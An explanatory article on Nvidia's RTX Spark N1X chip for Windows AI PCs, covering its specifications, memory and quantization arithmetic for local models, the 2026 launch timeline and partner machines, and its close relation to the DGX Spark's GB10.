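# Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X: the October 2026 launch of its Windows AI PC chip

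## What is RTX Spark, and what do its specifications mean?

RTX Spark is Nvidia's brand for a line of chips for Windows laptops and small desktops, and for the computers that PC makers build around them. The first of these chips, the N1X, launched in October 2026. Nvidia sells it mainly as a way to run AI on the owner's own machine. RTX Spark is unusual because the main processor, the graphics and the way the two share memory are all Nvidia's design. In a typical Windows PC, any Nvidia part is a separate graphics chip with its own memory. Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and Apple have long led the PC market, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia, Microsoft Launch RTX Spark PCs for AI Agents*. In the press release that introduced RTX Spark, Nvidia (2026) credited MediaTek, a firm best known for phone chips, with collaborating on the processor.

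The name RTX Spark is easy to confuse with DGX Spark, a small Linux desktop that Nvidia sells to AI developers. DGX Spark contains a closely related chip, the GB10, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enters the Windows PC market with RTX Spark* calls RTX Spark its "consumer-oriented sibling".

On its product page, Nvidia advertises RTX Spark as having a "Grace" central processor (CPU) with up to 20 cores, a "Blackwell" graphics processor (GPU) with up to 6,144 cores, up to 128 GB of unified memory, and up to 1 petaflop of AI performance. These figures are maximums; a second version of the N1X has fewer CPU and GPU cores and at most 64 GB of memory.

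### The processors

A central processing unit, or CPU, runs Windows and most ordinary programs. It has a few powerful cores, each of which can work quickly through a long and varied list of instructions. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of simpler cores that do the same kind of calculation on many pieces of data at once. Krewell (2009), in an Nvidia blog post since updated, says that CPUs have low latency, meaning they finish any one job soon, while GPUs have high throughput, meaning they get through a huge number of similar jobs every second. Graphics need high throughput because a screen has millions of pixels to fill at the same moment, and AI models need it because they consist mostly of multiplications.

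Nvidia calls the small arithmetic units in its GPUs CUDA cores, after CUDA, the software platform that lets programmers use an Nvidia GPU for general calculation as well as graphics. Roughly speaking, a CUDA core only does arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, while a CPU core also works out which operations to carry out. Comparing the N1X's 6,144 GPU cores with its 20 CPU cores therefore makes no sense. Comparing one Nvidia GPU with another is fairer, though still rough. The GeForce RTX 5070, a desktop gaming card, also has 6,144 CUDA cores, but Android Authority's *NVIDIA's RTX Spark looks like a PC chip* (2026) predicts that RTX Spark will fall well short of it in games because the chip has slower memory and much less electrical power.

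The GPU also contains Tensor Cores, which are larger and more specialised. A Tensor Core multiplies matrices (grids of numbers) and adds up the results in a single operation. Most of an AI model's computation is matrix multiplication, so these cores account for the petaflop, or 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, that Nvidia advertises. That figure applies to FP4, a format that uses only four bits for each number, and the rate is lower for formats that use more bits.

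Arm and x86 are instruction sets, the basic commands that a processor can carry out. Intel and AMD build x86 processors, while phones, Apple's recent Macs, Qualcomm's laptop chips and RTX Spark use Arm. A program built for x86 will not run directly on an Arm chip, so Microsoft includes a translator in Windows called Prism, which converts x86 instructions into Arm ones but makes programs run somewhat slower. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised at the unveiling that "every single application that Windows has ever run" would work on the N1X, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia RTX Spark Superchip could change the gaming PC landscape forever*. For older programs, that promise depends largely on Prism.

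### Memory and power

A computer's memory holds the data its processors are using, while its storage drive keeps files for later. In a PC with a separate graphics card, the CPU uses the system memory and the GPU uses the memory on the card, so data that both need must travel over a comparatively slow connection. The card's memory is also small, with Android Authority giving 16 or 32 GB as typical for a fast card. Unified memory is one large pool that both processors share. Phones and Apple's computers already work this way. The main practical argument for this design is that it can fit an AI model too big for a graphics card without splitting the model up. However, Windows and open programs use the same pool, so a machine with 128 GB never has all of it free for a model.

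Memory capacity is how many gigabytes the memory holds, and bandwidth is how many gigabytes the chip can read or write each second. Advertisements tend to stress capacity. For AI, capacity determines whether a model runs at all, and bandwidth largely determines how fast it writes. RTX Spark has very large capacity but middling bandwidth. PCGamesN gives the N1X 300 GB a second, while Android Authority puts graphics cards with dedicated memory at about 768. The Decoder's *Nvidia pitches RTX Spark* lists 546 for Apple's M4 Max, which also offers up to 128 GB of unified memory.

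The last specification a buyer is likely to see is TDP, or thermal design power. A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and TDP is the sustained power, in watts, that the cooling has to handle. Nvidia lists 45 to 80 W for laptops and 140 W for desktops. An RTX Spark laptop therefore has to shed about as much heat as an old 60 W filament light bulb, in the slimmest designs from a case 14 millimetres thick. Each laptop maker chooses a power level within Nvidia's range, so two laptops with the same chip can sustain different speeds over a long job. TDP is a poor guide to battery life because the chip uses only a small fraction of that power when it is just showing a web page.

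### What a model takes up

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Models differ mostly in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is good. The web explainer *Parameters* starts from the school equation for a straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, a slope and an intercept, and describes a model as the same kind of equation with billions of them. A model with "7 billion parameters" has 7 billion such numbers, according to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*. Most parameters are like the slope and are called weights, though people often use "weights" to mean all the parameters.

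Answering a question takes two phases. In the first, prefill, the computer processes the prompt's tokens many at a time. In the second, decode, it writes the reply one token at a time. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every new token requires a calculation with every parameter, so a 500-token reply means going through the full set about 500 times. Even a fast solid-state drive delivers data at roughly a twentieth of the speed of RTX Spark's memory, so a model that fetched its parameters from the drive for each token would be very slow. The parameters therefore have to stay in memory while the model is in use.

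Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Nvidia's *Sparks Fly* (2026) mentions one, DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active at a time. This means far less data has to be read per token, but the model still takes up just as much memory because the next token may need a different 13 billion.

The memory a model needs depends on how many bits each parameter takes. Developers usually release new models at 16 bits per parameter, according to Red Hat's *LLM quantization guide* (2026). Quantization rounds the parameters so that they fit in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so the rounding is severe. Formats such as Nvidia's NVFP4 recover some of the lost precision by giving each small group of parameters a shared scale factor.

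The size of the weights follows from one line of arithmetic. There are eight bits in a byte, so

**bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Take Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, offers for download. At 4 bits per parameter the weights come to 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 billion bytes, or 13.5 GB. At the original 16 bits they would take four times as much. The same formula gives these sizes for some larger models:

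| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| 284 billion | 568 GB | 284 GB | 142 GB |

Nvidia says RTX Spark can run models with 120 billion parameters. On a 128 GB machine, that is realistic only with quantization below 8 bits, since an 8-bit version would leave almost no memory for Windows. A model the size of DeepSeek v4 Flash does not fit even at 4 bits, which is consistent with Nvidia's suggestion to run it on two linked DGX Sparks.

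The result is a minimum, because a running model also needs memory for its software and for the KV cache, which stores data about the conversation so far. ApX's *Qwen 3.8 27B* estimates a total of about 17 GB for the 4-bit version with a fairly short conversation. (It lists the weights alone as 12.57 GB, which is the same 13.5 billion bytes measured in the slightly larger binary gigabyte.) Its allowance for the cache is probably too high, because it matches a model that stores this data at each of its 64 layers, the successive stages of the calculation, and Qwen's description has only 16 layers of the type that needs it. In other cases the formula falls further short. Android Authority puts GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, at around 80 GB, a third more than the 60 GB in the table. Part of such a gap can come from parameters that developers leave at higher precision because rounding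 them would do too much damage.

Quantization also makes a model faster because the chip has fewer bytes to read for each token. The explainer *Quantization* gives the rule of thumb that halving the bytes roughly doubles decode speed. The model loses some accuracy, and how much depends on how well it was converted. SemiAnalysis' *Quantization* warns that a buyer can learn little about speed or quality from a format's name alone, so two 4-bit versions of the same model may differ in quality.

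### Running a model locally

Most people use AI through a data centre. Their computer sends a request over the internet, a company's servers run the model, and the answer comes back. The user's computer does hardly any of the work, so it could be ten years old. When a model runs locally, the user's computer holds the parameters in its memory and does the calculation on its own chip. This needs no internet connection after the initial download. The model must have open weights, meaning that its developer has published the parameters for others to download, which rules out many of the best-known commercial models. Willison (2025), in *How to run an LLM on your laptop*, describes keeping a few such models on a USB stick as a faulty but compact encyclopedia in case civilization collapses.

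For everyday users, the appeal of running a model locally is saving money and keeping chats private. AI companies commonly charge by subscription or by the token, while a local model costs only the electricity once the owner has paid for the hardware. Hunt (2026), in *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, reports getting a local model running in about five minutes and no longer worrying about token limits or sending chats to the cloud. FlowingData's *Running an LLM on your laptop* (2025) quotes Giada Pistilli of Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, as saying that personal stories people tell a chatbot may end up "cooked into some of the models" if a company trains on them.

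Free use matters most for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating programs, files and the web. An agent may go through many rounds of reading and writing for one task, and a service that charges by use would bill for all of them. Nvidia's sales pitch for RTX Spark centres on agents, and the company promises on its product page that their work "all stays local". That is true only if the owner sets things up that way, because an agent on an RTX Spark PC can also send work to a data centre. According to Nvidia's press release, its software for controlling agents, OpenShell, can choose a local model when the user's privacy rules call for one, and can disguise personal details in requests to cloud models.

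## What did Nvidia announce in September 2026, and what went on sale?

Nvidia unveiled the RTX Spark chip with Microsoft around June 1 and promised computers "this fall". On September 3 it narrowed that to October. PC makers began taking preorders on October 7, and laptops went on sale on October 16. Nvidia had also promised compact desktops for October, but they came out on November 18, when only three makers had them ready.

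### The unveiling in Taipei

Jensen Huang presented RTX Spark in a keynote in Taipei, where the computer trade fair Computex takes place each year. Reports date the keynote to either May 31 or June 1, and both are right. Microsoft, Nvidia's partner, announced the news in *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026), dated May 31, while Nvidia's press release is dated June 1. Taipei is 15 hours ahead of Microsoft's headquarters in Washington state, so a Monday morning in Taipei is still Sunday there.

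In the press release, Nvidia listed six makers whose laptops and compact desktops would arrive in the fall: ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI. Models from Acer and Gigabyte were "to follow". Two days later, Manila Bulletin's *every confirmed nvidia rtx spark laptops announced at computex 2026* (2026) named one laptop from each of the six, including Lenovo's Yoga Pro 9n. Lenovo and its main RTX Spark laptop had therefore been named three months before the September announcement, when some journalists took Lenovo for a newcomer.

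### What Nvidia said on September 3

Nvidia announced at IFA, a consumer electronics fair in Berlin, that RTX Spark would launch in October. Its blog post from that day, *Sparks Fly*, is mostly about software, including simpler installation for AI agents and a free tool that spreads AI work across the PCs in a home. The post covers RTX Spark in a few short paragraphs near the end. Nvidia gave no exact date there, but wrote that Electronic Arts, Embark and Ubisoft had joined the companies bringing games to the chip.

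Nvidia wrote in its post that the newly announced designs "join the existing six OEMs shipping in October", which suggests that Lenovo and Acer would not be the first to sell PCs with the chip. (An OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, is here a company that sells PCs.) But a bullet point near the top of the post has RTX Spark arriving in October "with new Windows PCs from Lenovo and Acer", which could be misread to mean that those two companies would be first. Reuters reported it that way in a story that ran as Deccan Chronicle's *Lenovo, Acer To Launch First Windows PCs Powered By Nvidia's RTX Spark* (2026). Reuters also reported that Acer and Lenovo would join a growing list of manufacturers, which seems inconsistent with their being first.

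Lenovo was already one of the six, so its news in Berlin was a second laptop and the details of the one it had teased earlier. Acer was an addition, but Nvidia called its machine a "concept", a word PC makers often use for a design they have not committed to selling. Not all of the coverage reflected that caveat. In *NVIDIA RTX Spark PCs Packing 1 Petaflop Of Local AI*, Lilly (2026) quoted Nvidia's sentence about the concept but still counted Acer in the initial wave of launch partners. TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX Spark laptops, desktops arrive in October from six manufacturers* has the right number of companies in its headline, but the article names seven.

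### The machines from Lenovo and Acer

Lenovo aims both its laptops at people who make videos, images or software. The Yoga Pro 9n is the more powerful of the two, with up to 128 GB of unified memory and up to 4 TB of storage, according to Thurrott's *IFA 2026* (2026). It has a 15.3-inch OLED screen and weighs 3.64 pounds (1.65 kg), more than the three pounds Nvidia gave in June for the lightest RTX Spark laptops. It comes with a 140 W power adapter, according to Engadget's *Lenovo unveils two Yoga laptops with NVIDIA's RTX Spark*.

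The Yoga 9n 2-in-1 has a 16-inch touchscreen that folds all the way round, so the laptop can be used as a large tablet for drawing. It is heavier, at 4.28 pounds (1.94 kg), and comes with at most 64 GB of memory and 2 TB of storage. Its battery holds 99.99 watt-hours, compared with 92.5 for the Pro 9n. Airlines generally require permission to carry a battery above 100 watt-hours on board. Thurrott lists the price and release date of both laptops as still to be announced.

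Acer's desktop is a mini PC that, according to TechSpot, has the full 20-core chip and 128 GB of memory. Acer did not confirm a price or release date.

### Two versions with one name

Until September, Nvidia had described only the 20-core N1X. The 18-core version turned up on its website at the time of IFA. *Sparks Fly* does not mention it, which may be why many readers missed it. Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* (2026) set out the limits of each version as they stood then, and by mid-November one of them had changed on Nvidia's product page:

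| | 20-core N1X | 18-core N1X |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cores | 6,144 | 5,120 |
| Sold in | Laptops and compact desktops | Laptops only |
| Memory, early September | 24 to 128 GB | 24 or 32 GB |
| Memory, mid-November | Up to 128 GB | Up to 64 GB |

The advertised maximum of 128 GB has always applied only to the 20-core version. The 18-core version started with 32 GB and now has 64 GB. Nvidia gives no reason for the increase on the product page.

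The difference is large for running AI models. A 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters takes about 35 GB, which is too much for an 18-core laptop under the September limit but fits under the November one. A 4-bit model with 120 billion parameters would leave almost no memory for Windows even on a 64 GB machine, so in practice Nvidia's claim about models of that size holds only for 20-core machines with more than 64 GB.

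PC makers can pair the 20-core chip with as little as 24 GB of memory, so a buyer can't tell which chip a PC has from its memory size. Lenovo's 2-in-1, for example, has at most 64 GB, but TechSpot reports that it has the full 6,144 GPU cores. Because Nvidia sells both versions of the chip as the N1X, a buyer has to check the core counts and the memory separately.

The smaller version is meant partly to lower prices, and Windows Central expected it to allow laptops closer to $2,000. Lilly thought it might not arrive until after October. Nvidia's September post doesn't settle the timing because it mentions only the 20-core processor.

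### What Nvidia kept back

About a month before the launch, Nvidia still would not give prices. A TechRadar reporter who attended its Berlin event asked whether there would be a model that students could afford (*Nvidia's game-changing RTX Spark laptops are coming in October*, 2026). The spokesperson looked "slightly doubtful" but suggested that Nvidia had more configurations to announce for different budgets. Lenovo also gave no prices, but Engadget was more forgiving because the component market was so unstable.

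Nvidia also withheld performance figures. The reporter could play games on some of the laptops and watch AI demonstrations, and was impressed, but Nvidia did not allow benchmarks or changes to the settings. Such a demonstration can show that a game runs acceptably on the chip at Nvidia's chosen settings, but readers can't tell much from it about how the chip compares with a rival, because nobody can run the rival under the same conditions.

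Several laptops from other makers were on display but switched off, and journalists were not supposed to pick them up. The reporter found this odd for products due in shops the following month. The machines may have been finished, though, and the first laptops did arrive on time.

Without complete release dates, it was impossible to tell which manufacturer would ship first. Even Microsoft, Nvidia's partner in the project, had not given a date for its Surface Laptop Ultra. Windows Central expected shipping to begin in October "depending on the OEM", and devices from all the major makers to follow by the end of the year.

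### Preorders and the first laptops

Microsoft gave that date on October 7, at a San Francisco event that Chiappetta and Killian (2026), in *Windows, Surface And RTX Spark Event*, described as the formal launch of its RTX Spark computers. Wilson (2026), in *Microsoft announces Surface Laptop Ultra with Nvidia RTX Spark*, reported that the two computers were the Surface Laptop Ultra and the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, a small desktop for programmers. Only the laptop was ready. The Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu (2026), in *Bemutatkoztak az RTX Spark alapú Windows laptopok*, reported that the Dev Box would follow in November.

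Other makers opened preorders the same day. *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices* (Roach, 2026) gave a starting price of $2,599 and a first shipping date of Friday, October 16. The picture at the top of *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?* (Hunt, 2026), a round-up of the models open for preorder, shows the Surface Laptop Ultra, the ASUS ProArt P16, the MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+, the HP OmniBook Ultra 16 and Dell's XPS Creator Edition. It doesn't show any laptops from Lenovo, which had publicised its own heavily in Berlin.

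Sales began on October 16 as planned. CoRRiENTE's *NVIDIA「RTX Spark」搭載ノートPCがASUS・Dell・HP・Lenovo・Microsoft・MSIから発売* (2026) reported that ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI were all selling RTX Spark laptops through their own online stores and large retailers around the world. Nvidia had named the same six makers in June. By October, ASUS had also added a smaller laptop, the ProArt P14.

All six took part, but they did not necessarily all have laptops in stock everywhere on the first day. *OEMs roll out Nvidia RTC Spark laptops* (Gibson, 2026) uses the vaguer phrase "rolling out". Availability could vary by brand even within one country. After October 16, the Malaysian retailer EMARQUE had laptops from ASUS, Microsoft and MSI in stock, ready to ship within three working days (*RTX Spark Laptops*, 2026). Both Lenovo laptops had a Malaysian price and could be bought, but customers might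 have to wait because EMARQUE ordered each one from Lenovo and could confirm a dispatch date only after payment. HP had not set any Malaysian prices.

Some of the software was not quite finished either. Nvidia had said in June that Adobe's updates for RTX Spark would start arriving with the computers. On launch day, according to Gibson, Photoshop and Premiere supported the chip natively only in beta versions, and Adobe's Substance 3D was still to come.

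### The desktops arrive late

Nvidia wrote in its September post that new "compact" RTX Spark PCs were coming in October, which TechSpot and Lilly reasonably took to include desktops. But only laptops launched in October. Desktops went on sale on November 18, when *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026) announced on Nvidia's blog that models from ASUS, Dell and MSI were available. Nvidia had missed its October date by two and a half weeks, but it met its looser June promise of "this fall".

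All of these desktops use the 20-core chip, with up to 128 GB of memory. Walker suggests leaving one on at home so that agents can continue long tasks while the owner takes a laptop elsewhere. Mini PCs from Acer, Gigabyte and HP were "coming soon", as was Microsoft's Dev Box, although HP and Microsoft were among the original six makers.

The table below lists the models that the companies and retailers have named and shows the status of the desktops on November 18. HP's smaller laptop, the OmniBook X 14, was on the June list but not in Hunt's October picture.

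| Maker | Laptops | Compact desktop |
|---|---|---|
| ASUS | ProArt P14, ProArt P16 | ProArt GR1X, on sale |
| Dell | XPS 16 Creator Edition | On sale |
| HP | OmniBook Ultra 16, OmniBook X 14 | Coming soon |
| Lenovo | Yoga Pro 9n, Yoga 9n 2-in-1 | None named |
| Microsoft | Surface Laptop Ultra | Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, coming soon |
| MSI | Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | EdgeMesa N AI+, on sale |
| Acer | None named | Mini PC, coming soon |
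| Gigabyte | None named | AI TOP AERO, coming soon |

Gigabyte's case is the most confusing because the company had given a launch date of November 11. Its AI TOP AERO is a desktop of about one litre with the 20-core chip and up to 128 GB of memory. TechRadar's *Gigabyte unveils its Nvidia Spark-powered AI workstation*, published on November 14, reported that the launch date had passed and the machine still had no price. On November 18, Nvidia was still describing Gigabyte's mini PC as on its way. Acer's desktop, previously a "concept", was by then a product that Nvidia expected soon. Whether either machine had reached buyers by early December remains unconfirmed.

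## How is the N1X built, and how do its two versions differ?

The N1X in every RTX Spark computer combines two pieces of silicon, called dies, in a single package. One die holds the Arm processor and the connections to memory, screens and storage, and the other holds the graphics processor. Together they have 70 billion transistors, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Computex 2026 Keynote* (2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both dies on a 3 nm process, a name that refers to a manufacturing generation rather than a physical measurement.

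Nvidia has published little about the N1X's internal design. It has published much more about the GB10, the nearly identical chip in the DGX Spark, which hardware sites have been able to test for about a year. Most of the detail about the N1X's design therefore comes from the GB10.

### The processor die

MediaTek designed the processor die, but its 20 cores are standard designs from Arm. Ten are fast Cortex-X925 cores, and ten are slower Cortex-A725 cores, which are smaller and use less power. In *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip CPU Analysis*, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, reports finding the same mix under the microscope. The X925 was originally a phone core, and MediaTek's Dimensity 9400 phone chip has one, according to Android Authority. Sohail reports in *RTX Spark Features Altered Cortex-X925 Cores* that Nvidia's version is altered for PC work, combining features from two generations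 of MediaTek phone chips.

Nvidia calls this processor "Grace", the same name as its data-centre processor. The shared name is misleading because Nvidia's server boards use a different family of Arm cores, Neoverse, as heise online's *Nvidia publishes details of the powerful GB10 combination processor* points out.

Chips and Cheese's *Inside Nvidia GB10’s Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side* has the most detailed measurements, taken on a DGX Spark accessed remotely. The A725 cores ran at 2.8 GHz and the X925 cores at up to 3.9 or 4 GHz, depending on their position on the die. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) gives a peak of 4.1 GHz for RTX Spark.

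The cores form two clusters of ten. heise online wrote that one cluster has all the fast cores and the other all the economical ones, but Chips and Cheese measured a working machine and found five of each type in each cluster, which is more convincing. The layout matters because Windows has to assign every task to a core, and this would be easier if each cluster had only one type. Microsoft says it has tuned Windows' performance and power management for the chip's mixed design.

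Between the cores and the main memory are several caches, which are small, fast stores for data that a core has used recently or is likely to need soon. A core looks in the nearest cache first and goes further out only if the data isn't there. Chips and Cheese measured these delays for an X925 core in the GB10:

| Where the data is | Size | Delay (billionths of a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 cache, one per core | 2 MB | 3 |
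| Level 3 cache, one per cluster | 8 or 16 MB | 14 |
| System-level cache, shared with the GPU | 16 MB | 42 |
| Main memory | 128 GB | 113 |

Reading from main memory takes 113 billionths of a second, nearly 40 times as long as reading from the level 2 cache. That is still quick for this type of memory. Chips and Cheese measured over 140 on AMD's Strix Halo, a rival chip of similar design. The A725 cores have a quarter as much level 2 cache, so they more often have to fetch data from slower caches or main memory.

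Sources also disagree about the size of the level 3 cache. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia (2025) gave 16 MB for each cluster, but Chips and Cheese found 8 MB in one cluster, and the operating system reported the same. The site guesses that the smaller cache saves die space.

### The graphics die and the link to it

Nvidia designed the graphics die itself, using Blackwell, the same design generation as its GeForce RTX 50 gaming cards. The die has 6,144 CUDA cores in 48 blocks of 128, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The blocks also contain Tensor Cores for AI and units for ray tracing, a way of drawing realistic light and reflections. Nvidia's slides list 31 trillion operations a second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A CUDA core can do two operations per clock cycle, a multiplication and an addition, so that figure implies a GPU clock of about 2.5 GHz.

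The GPU has 24 MB of cache and no memory of its own. The memory controllers, the circuits that read and write the LPDDR5X chips, are all on the processor die. According to HWCooling's *GB10 or N1X?*, MediaTek designed them, which is surprising given how heavily Nvidia's GPU depends on them. Data that isn't in the GPU's cache has to travel from the memory through the processor die to the graphics die.

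The data travels over NVLink-C2C, a version of the connection Nvidia uses between chips in its data-centre machines. The link carries about 600 GB a second, which Nvidia says is roughly five times as fast as PCI Express (PCIe) Gen 5, the usual connection between a PC's processor and its graphics card.

The link also keeps the caches on both dies consistent. Suppose the CPU changes a number that the GPU has cached. Without hardware support, software would have to clear the GPU's old copy before the GPU could safely continue. The N1X's hardware does this automatically in both directions, so programs are simpler to write and waste less time.

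Programs can benefit from shared memory only if the operating system lets them. In 2025, heise online warned that Windows 11, unlike Linux, did not support true unified memory. On Strix Halo, the CPU and GPU used the same physical memory, but Windows gave each its own area, so data had to be copied between them. It said only Microsoft could fix this. The warning came more than a year before the first RTX Spark laptops, so it may no longer apply.

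### How fast is the memory?

Memory bandwidth depends on how many bits the chip can move at once and how often it moves them. The N1X has a 256-bit memory bus, so each transfer carries 32 bytes. The memory interface supports up to 9,400 million transfers a second:

**32 bytes × 9,400 million transfers a second = about 301 GB a second**

Nvidia gives the same result for the GB10 in its slides, and StorageReview rounds it to 300 GB a second for RTX Spark. But the DGX Spark's memory runs slower than the chip allows. Chips and Cheese found it set to 8,533 million transfers a second, or 273 GB a second, which matches Nvidia's specifications for the DGX Spark. That is probably why Android Authority also gave 273 for RTX Spark. If the RTX Spark machines run their memory at full speed, it is about 10% faster than the DGX Spark's. Nvidia's specification table for the N1X lists the type of memory but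 not its bandwidth, so buyers can't use it to check a particular laptop.

In early coverage, Notebookcheck and Wccftech's *NVIDIA enters PC space with RTX Spark* both reported a memory bandwidth of 600 GB a second, about twice the memory's 301 GB a second. The higher figure is the speed of the link between the two dies, which doesn't change how fast the memory can deliver data. Reading 60 GB of model weights from memory therefore takes at least a fifth of a second.

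The 600 GB a second figure also counts traffic in both directions. Nvidia calls it "aggregate" bandwidth, and TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* (2025) compares it with PCIe traffic both ways. If the link is equally fast each way, it can carry about 300 GB a second to the GPU, almost exactly what the memory can supply. The GPU's 24 MB cache doesn't help much with a large model either, because it can hold less than a two-thousandth of a 60 GB model.

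The CPU and GPU share this bandwidth. In Chips and Cheese's tests, the CPU cores alone couldn't use all of it, which suggests that the wide bus is mainly for the GPU. When the GPU was reading 231 GB a second, the time a CPU core took to fetch data from memory rose from 113 to over 350 nanoseconds. Running a large model in the background may therefore slow down other programs, even if the CPU has little to do.

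### Screens, storage and the NPU

The processor die also drives the screens. The GB10 supports up to four at once, three over DisplayPort at 4K and one over HDMI at up to 8K. Nvidia lists both DisplayPort and HDMI for the N1X, but each PC maker decides which ports to fit.

The circuits that compress and decompress video are on the graphics die. heise online found this odd because designers usually put them with the processor, so that the GPU can stay off while someone watches a film. On this chip, at least part of the graphics die has to be powered on during playback.

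Storage, Wi-Fi and other devices connect through PCIe. HotHardware says RTX Spark chips offer a mix of Gen 5 and older Gen 4 lanes. A solid-state drive normally uses four lanes, which at Gen 5 speed can carry about 16 GB a second in each direction.

The N1X also has a neural processing unit, or NPU, a small processor that runs AI models using little power. Nvidia hardly mentions it, and leaves it out of both the specification table and the diagram of the GB10 shown at Hot Chips. But 吕 (2026), in *RTX Spark N1X GPU规模 最多6144个CUDA核心*, reported that Nvidia's Windows driver from July contains an "NVIDIA NPU" entry. The entry's device ID belongs to Nvidia's Deep Learning Accelerator, which Nvidia has used in chips for cars and robots.

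RTX Spark has an NPU largely because Microsoft requires one that can do at least 40 trillion operations a second for a PC to carry the Copilot+ label. RTX Spark meets that requirement, according to All Things How. The NPU handles background features such as Recall, which lets users search what they have previously seen on their screen. The GPU runs chatbots and image generators, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Nvidia’s AI Hardware Comes to Windows in RTX Spark PCs* (2026). A buyer who wants to run large models can mostly ignore the NPU.

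### The 20-core and 18-core versions

Nvidia lists the same generation of Tensor Cores, the same video hardware and the same power range for both versions of the N1X. They differ in the number of cores and in how much memory they support:

| | 20-core N1X | 18-core N1X | Smaller version as a share of the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Fast and economical cores | 10 + 10 | Probably 9 + 9 | 90% |
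| CUDA cores | 6,144 | 5,120 | 83% |
| Blocks of 128 CUDA cores | 48 | 40 | 83% |
| Maximum memory | 128 GB | 64 GB | 50% |
| Memory bandwidth | About 300 GB/s | Not published | Unknown |
| Power in laptops | 45 to 80 W | 45 to 80 W | Same |

Nvidia doesn't say which two processor cores are missing from the smaller version. In June, HotHardware reported a rumour of an 18-core chip with nine cores of each type and 5,120 CUDA cores. Nvidia later confirmed the totals of 18 cores and 5,120 CUDA cores, so the nine-and-nine split is probably right too. If so, the smaller version has one fewer fast core and one fewer power-efficient core, which few people would notice in everyday use.

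The smaller version may well be the same chip with some parts switched off. Chipmakers often do this so they can still sell chips with a defect in a few cores, but Nvidia hasn't confirmed it here.

It is less certain that the two versions have the same memory bandwidth, but both probably have the 256-bit bus. A lower maximum capacity doesn't require a narrower bus, because a maker can fit smaller memory chips to the same number of connections. HotHardware expected some RTX Spark chips to have a bus half as wide, but only in the cheaper N1 line, which is separate from the N1X.

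If so, the smaller version should generate text about as fast as the larger one when running the same model, since that speed depends mostly on bandwidth. It would be up to 17% slower at work that depends on the GPU's arithmetic, such as reading a long prompt or generating images. Many buyers will care more about its lower memory limit.

### Power limits

The N1X's two dies share one power limit, 140 W in desktops and 45 to 80 W in laptops, and the chip divides that power according to what each die is doing. A game that keeps the processor busy therefore leaves less power for the graphics.

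The laptop with the lowest power limit gives the chip about a third as much power as a desktop does, but the chip won't be three times slower. A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, so its power use rises faster than its speed. A laptop therefore saves a lot of power by running the chip a few hundred megahertz below its top speed. Tasks limited by memory speed should slow down least, because a lower GPU clock doesn't slow the memory.

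The chip can probably exceed its power limit for short periods. HotHardware expected much higher peaks and pointed to a leak about a laptop with a 245 W power supply. That supply also has to run the screen and charge the battery, so its rating doesn't show how much power the chip uses.

After those first moments, the chip's speed depends on cooling. StorageReview had found that DGX Spark machines from different brands performed almost identically because they all used essentially the same Nvidia design with the same power limit. It didn't expect the same of RTX Spark laptops, whose makers choose their own cooling. A thick laptop with good fans can hold a high clock speed for an hour, while a thin, quiet one with the same chip must slow down once it gets hot. A benchmark result for one RTX Spark laptop is only a rough guide to another, especially if the test lasted a few minutes.

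According to heise online, the two dies need separate power circuits on the motherboard, and laptop makers were "cursing" over the cost and the space. Each circuit has to handle the full 80 W because either die might briefly need most of it.

### How close is it to the DGX Spark?

According to StorageReview, Nvidia told journalists in June that the full RTX Spark chip was "based on the same system" as the DGX Spark. Jensen Huang had said earlier in a webcast that a processor called N1 would go into the DGX Spark, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Huang says upcoming DGX Spark systems are powered by N1* took this as confirmation that the chips were identical. ServeTheHome's *NVIDA Introduces RTX Spark* (2026) said it wasn't clear whether the N1X was a new chip or a renamed GB10. Timm's *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*, a review published the day before the laptops went on sale, treats the N1X as the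 architecture that first appeared as the GB10 in 2025.

The core counts, the manufacturing process, the link and the width of the memory bus all match, so the two probably share most or all of their silicon. The machines around them differ more:

| | RTX Spark with the 20-core N1X | DGX Spark with the GB10 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Windows 11 | DGX OS, a version of Ubuntu Linux |
| Memory bandwidth | About 300 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
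| Chip power | 45 to 80 W in laptops, 140 W in desktops | 140 W |
| Fast networking | None in laptops | ConnectX-7, 200 gigabits a second |

ConnectX-7 is a separate Nvidia network chip that uses eight PCIe lanes in the DGX Spark. It mainly links two of the machines so that they can run a model too large for one. Few laptop owners would do that, and leaving the chip out saves money, power and board space. StorageReview hoped that makers would use the savings for faster storage. In June it was still unclear whether the RTX Spark desktops would have the chip, which matters to anyone hoping to link two of them cheaply.

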